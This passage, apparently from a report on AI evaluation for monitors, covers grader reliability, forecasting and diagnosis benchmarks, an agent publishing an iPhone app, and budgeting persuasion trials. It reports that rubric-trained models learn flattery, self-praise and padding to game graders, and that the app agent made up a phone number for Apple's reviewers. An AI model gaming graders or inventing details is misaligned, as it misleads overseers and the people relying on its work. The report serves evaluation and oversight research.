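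A grader that works well on human writing may not work as well on AI writing, which is what a monitor needs to grade. *BenGER* (2026) tested graders on answers to German legal problems. For the correctness of the result, the correlation between grader and human marks fell from 0.76 on human-written answers to 0.62 on AI-written ones. Because the human reviewers also disagreed widely, the study tested whether a grader could stand in for one of them. The main grader, measured against the marks of the problems' creators, passed this test on human-written answers but failed it on AI-written ones.

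Agreement among AI graders can also hide disagreement among experts. Akarajaradwong (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave three trained examiners and 26 models the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The examiners and models gave similar marks to ten answers. The other five reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive legal citation, a case the official marking rules did not cover. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points and the third gave them 1 or 2. None of the models took the third examiner's view, so a monitor who saw only their marks would have missed the disagreement.

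A clearer rubric does not necessarily bring graders closer to human judgment. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a way to clarify rubrics without using human marks. The method made graders agree more with one another, but not with people. Agreement among graders therefore cannot replace a sample marked by experts.

Such a sample can also correct a grader's errors. Suppose experts and a grader both mark 200 outputs, and the grader alone marks another 2,000. The monitor takes the grader's pass rate on the 2,000 and adds the average difference between the experts' marks and the grader's on the 200. If about half the outputs deserve to pass and the grader's errors are equally common in both directions, the standard error is

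√(d/200 + 0.25/2,000),

where d is the share of outputs on which the experts and the grader disagree. The 200 expert marks alone would give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If d is 10%, adding the grader reduces it to 2.5 points, which is as good as having experts mark twice as many outputs. If d is 30%, the standard error rises to 4.0 points, and the monitor would do better to ignore the grader.

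### When developers train against the grader

Developers can also use a cheap grader to train models on writing, advice and other tasks that have no answer key. This gives more abilities a score, but models also learn whatever raises the score, including behavior the rubric's author never meant to reward.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways that grading with rubrics can go wrong. In one, the grader gives credit for criteria the work does not meet. The researchers detected this by having three leading models from different families grade the same work. Training with a stronger grader greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

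A grader can also apply the rubric correctly when the rubric itself leaves out something important. For example, a rubric that gives a point for each risk mentioned would reward a report that lists fifty trivial ones. A stronger grader can't fix this. In the experiment, graders with the rubric preferred the model after training, while judges who assessed the work as a whole, without the rubric, preferred the model from before training.

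*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the tricks that models learn from rubric-based training. It also describes a testbed for studying how training exploits a known bias planted in a grader.

A monitor can reduce the risk by keeping its own rubrics and graders out of developers' training. It should also occasionally ask experts which of two models' work they prefer overall, without giving them a rubric. If rubric scores rise for several releases but the experts' preferences don't change, the scores have probably become a less accurate measure of ability.

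Some professional work can be scored without a model grader. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* describes Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks that a program scores against hidden reference answers. About every six months, some private tasks are made public and older public ones are retired, which limits the chance that models have trained on the tasks. This kind of scoring only works for tasks that have a reference answer.

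### Judgments that events can settle

A judgment may be hard to make but easy to score once the facts are known. A forecast is the clearest example. The evaluator asks for the probability of an event by a certain date, waits, and calculates the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Nobody can leak the answers to a model in advance, because they do not exist yet.

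A single forecast is weak evidence of a model's forecasting skill, since unlikely events sometimes happen. Suppose two models answer the same questions, their average scores differ by 0.02, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. Detecting the gap with 80% power would take about 440 questions, and the outcomes of all of them would have to be known first. Questions about next month can be scored quickly but can't test foresight over several years.

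Medicine has cases in which the answer is already known. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test of step-by-step diagnosis. A doctor or an AI system starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. Another model has the case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. If the real patient never had a requested test, this model makes up a plausible result.

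Microsoft published results from this benchmark in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the company's system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

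Even when the correct diagnosis is known, someone has to decide whether a differently worded answer means the same disease. Nori and colleagues used a model grader with a five-point scale written by physicians, and counted a diagnosis as correct if it would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged. When physicians checked the grader on 112 diagnoses, their agreement with it (kappa) was 0.70 for the AI system's diagnoses and 0.87 for those made by people. In four of the five disagreements, the grader was too strict.

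The benchmark also adds up the estimated cost of the tests, which helps show whether the system chose them well. In the 2025 version, accuracy alone would have made two systems look almost equal. OpenAI's o3 reached 78.6% accuracy at $7,850 per case, and Microsoft's system, which has a model play a panel of doctors with different roles, reached 79.9% at $2,397.

The October study compared the system with physicians working alone, not with specialist teams. The simulation also could not show whether patients would recover faster. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital in which the system will help sort patients in emergency waiting rooms.

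Monitors can score diagnoses, forecasts and predictions about finished but unpublished experiments against outcomes. Outcomes are much less useful for scoring choices. If a company enters a market and fails, nobody learns what would have happened if it had stayed out. Monitors can partly address this by asking for a prediction with each choice, such as how likely a proposed experiment is to work, but a good forecaster may still choose unimportant experiments.

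### An agent publishes an iPhone app

An open-world evaluation is a long task in a real setting, run once or a few times and judged by people who read the record of what the agent did. People can step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being studied. Shadow evaluations apply a similar approach to unpublished research.

CRUX, a project led from Princeton University, regularly runs such evaluations. In the first, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the agent's programming than in whether it could handle forms, certificates and a review process that neither it nor they controlled.

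The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had a virtual Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account. In 45 minutes, it wrote an app for breathing exercises, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

People stepped in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's rules or faults in the setup, such as a crash in the agent's software. The fifth was avoidable and happened because the agent could not find login details the team had already given it. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which the team noticed only when it later reviewed the logs. Recording only a pass would have left out the made-up number and a sound switch in the app that did nothing.

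Building and submitting the app cost only $25. The total reached roughly $1,000 because the agent checked for Apple's reply every five minutes. Partway through, the agent changed its method without being told to, which cut the running cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

One success proves that an agent can do the task, at least with the help it was given, but not how often it would succeed. After one success in one attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

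Knowing that something is possible can justify action when attempts are cheap. If each submission cost $25 and only one in ten succeeded, a spammer would pay $250 per published app, plus the cost of waiting for approval. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warned Apple four weeks before they published the result.

A single case also can't show a trend or reliably rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Repeating the task with each new model would help, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) predicts more such repeated case studies. But the internet changes between runs, so a later agent could find published accounts of the first attempt and succeed partly because of them.

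Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating in advance what an evaluation is meant to measure. In January 2026, hundreds of agents at the software company Cursor spent a week writing a web browser with more than a million lines of code. The project was strong evidence that agents can work together for days on a defined task, but weaker evidence that they can produce software people would want to use. Observers argued about the result partly because Cursor had not specified which of these it was testing.

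Kapoor and colleagues also recommend doing trial runs to find faults in the setup, recording every human intervention, and publishing the costs and logs. Publishing the logs matters because they can be too long for one team to read in full. Where the budget allows several attempts, they suggest reporting the success rate for a given amount of money, which is more informative than the best result alone.

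### Using judges who already exist

Many fields already have competitions in which people judge one another's work, and Epoch AI proposes entering AI work in them. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges marked AI solutions by the criteria they used for students. The organizers had refined those criteria over decades, so AI evaluators didn't have to build their own grading system. Epoch AI also suggests using best-paper awards, law reviews and short-story contests as tests. It expects these to be messier than current benchmarks but in many ways more informative.

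The Olympiad suits this purpose unusually well because every contestant answers the same questions and receives a score. A prize with one winner provides much less information. In a contest with 500 entries, a model as good as the other entrants would have a 1 in 500 chance of winning. It would lose 100 contests in a row about 82% of the time, so a long run of defeats would not show that it was below average. Judges' full scores, or at least their shortlists, would be more useful.

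Peer review is an inconsistent way to judge AI-written papers, and developers can report only the acceptances unless they register every submission beforehand. The submissions would also give reviewers, who are mostly volunteers, more to read. Telling reviewers that an AI wrote a paper may change their verdict, but hiding it means experimenting on them without their consent.

Comparisons with human contestants may also become harder to interpret as contestants start using AI. If a model loses to a novelist who used that same model, the result doesn't show how the model compares with an unaided writer.

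Paying judges avoids some of these problems. In the Remote Labor Index, which Epoch AI describes, people compare AI work on real projects from freelancing websites with a human freelancer's work. The judges have agreed to take part, and every model can attempt the same projects, but this brings back the expense of human judging.

### One trial or a hundred tests?

Suppose a monitor has $28,000, the earlier estimate for comparing two models in a persuasion trial. The same money would pay for 100 automatic tests of coding and mathematics at $280 each. The value of either choice is roughly

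V = q × d × a × L,

where q is the chance that an important change has happened without anyone noticing, d is the chance that the measurement detects it, a is the chance that this changes a decision, such as whether to delay a release, and L is the cost of missing the change.

In a hypothetical example, a monitor tests coding all the time but last tested persuasion a year ago, so an unnoticed change is more likely in persuasion. But a result about persuasion is less likely to affect a decision than one about coding, because developers have vaguer thresholds for persuasion.

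| | 100 automatic tests | One persuasion trial |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unnoticed change (q) | 2% | 15% |
| Chance of detecting it (d) | 95% | 80% |
| Chance that this changes a decision (a) | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of all three | 0.95% | 3.6% |
| Cost of missing the change (L) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected value | $95,000 | $360,000 |

The trial is worth almost four times as much, although it is less sensitive and less likely to lead anyone to act. Most of its advantage comes from how little the monitor knows about persuasion, and the result reverses under some other assumptions.

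| Change to the assumptions | 100 automatic tests | One persuasion trial |
|---|---|---|
| Someone ran a similar trial last month, so q for persuasion is 2% | $95,000 | $48,000 |
| Developers would probably ignore the result, so a for persuasion is 5% | $95,000 | $60,000 |
| Nobody has tested a new model's coding yet, so q for coding is 20% | $950,000 | $360,000 |
| Someone ran a trial last month, but missing a change in persuasion would cost $1 billion | $95,000 | $4.8 million |

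With the other starting figures unchanged, the automatic tests become the better choice if the chance of an unnoticed change in persuasion falls below about 4%, the chance that a detected change affects a decision falls below about 8%, or the cost of missing a change in persuasion falls below about $2.6 million. They are also the better choice if the trial has too few participants. With about 400 people per group instead of 2,450, the trial would be cheaper but would have only a 21% chance of detecting a 2-point difference.

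False alarms reduce the value of both options. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an unnecessary delay costs $1 million, the values in the first table fall to about $71,000 and $347,000. This assumes that the monitor combines the 100 tests into one verdict. If each test instead had its own independent 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm would be almost certain.

Most monitors can choose to run only some of a domain's tests, and the first few usually provide most of the information. If ten automatic tests would detect a change in coding 90% of the time, they would be worth $90,000. The other 90 tests would cost $25,200 and add only $5,000 of value. A monitor with a slightly larger budget could run both the ten tests and the trial.

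Nobody has a good estimate of the harm from missing a change in the case of manipulation or loss of control, so this is the weakest number in the calculation. A monitor can still work backward by calculating how great the harm would have to be to justify a trial, then judging whether that much harm is plausible.

### What monitors can do now

Monitors can make their existing results less misleading without running new tests. The simplest way is to list the abilities they have not tested and label them "untested." If a report omits an ability, readers can easily assume that someone tested it and found nothing. When a model refuses to attempt a test, the result should also get its own label instead of a score of zero.

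Publishing results by domain alongside any overall index lets readers apply their own weights. Someone worried about fraud can then check the persuasion results instead of relying on an average dominated by mathematics.

Every costly measurement should also carry the date of the fieldwork and the names of the models tested. The publication date can make old evidence look new. In December 2026, part of such a report might look like this:

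| Ability | Last major measurement | Newest models tested | Age of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long software tasks | November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a month |
| Writing an original AI research paper | Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | About five months |
| Persuasion in short conversations | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About seven months |
| Helping beginners with laboratory work | August 2025 | Models from mid-2025 | About 16 months |
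| Influencing one official over several months | None | None | Untested |

Cheap tests can help a monitor decide when to replace its oldest results. It might run a simulated-audience test on every new model and pay for a human trial only when the score jumps. Suppose a developer releases ten models a year, one in ten is much more persuasive than its predecessor, and the cheap test flags 70% of those and 20% of the others. The monitor would then run 2.5 human trials a year on average and catch 70% of the important changes. At $28,000 a trial, this would cost about $70,000 a year, compared with $280,000 for a trial of every model.

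The saving depends on whether the cheap test tracks persuasion. A test unrelated to persuasion that flagged a quarter of all models would catch only a quarter of the important changes, the same as choosing models at random. Simulated audiences rank models' persuasiveness so differently that a monitor can't assume the cheap test tracks it. The monitor should therefore also run an occasional trial on a model that the test did not flag, and run one after a fixed period even if no score has changed.
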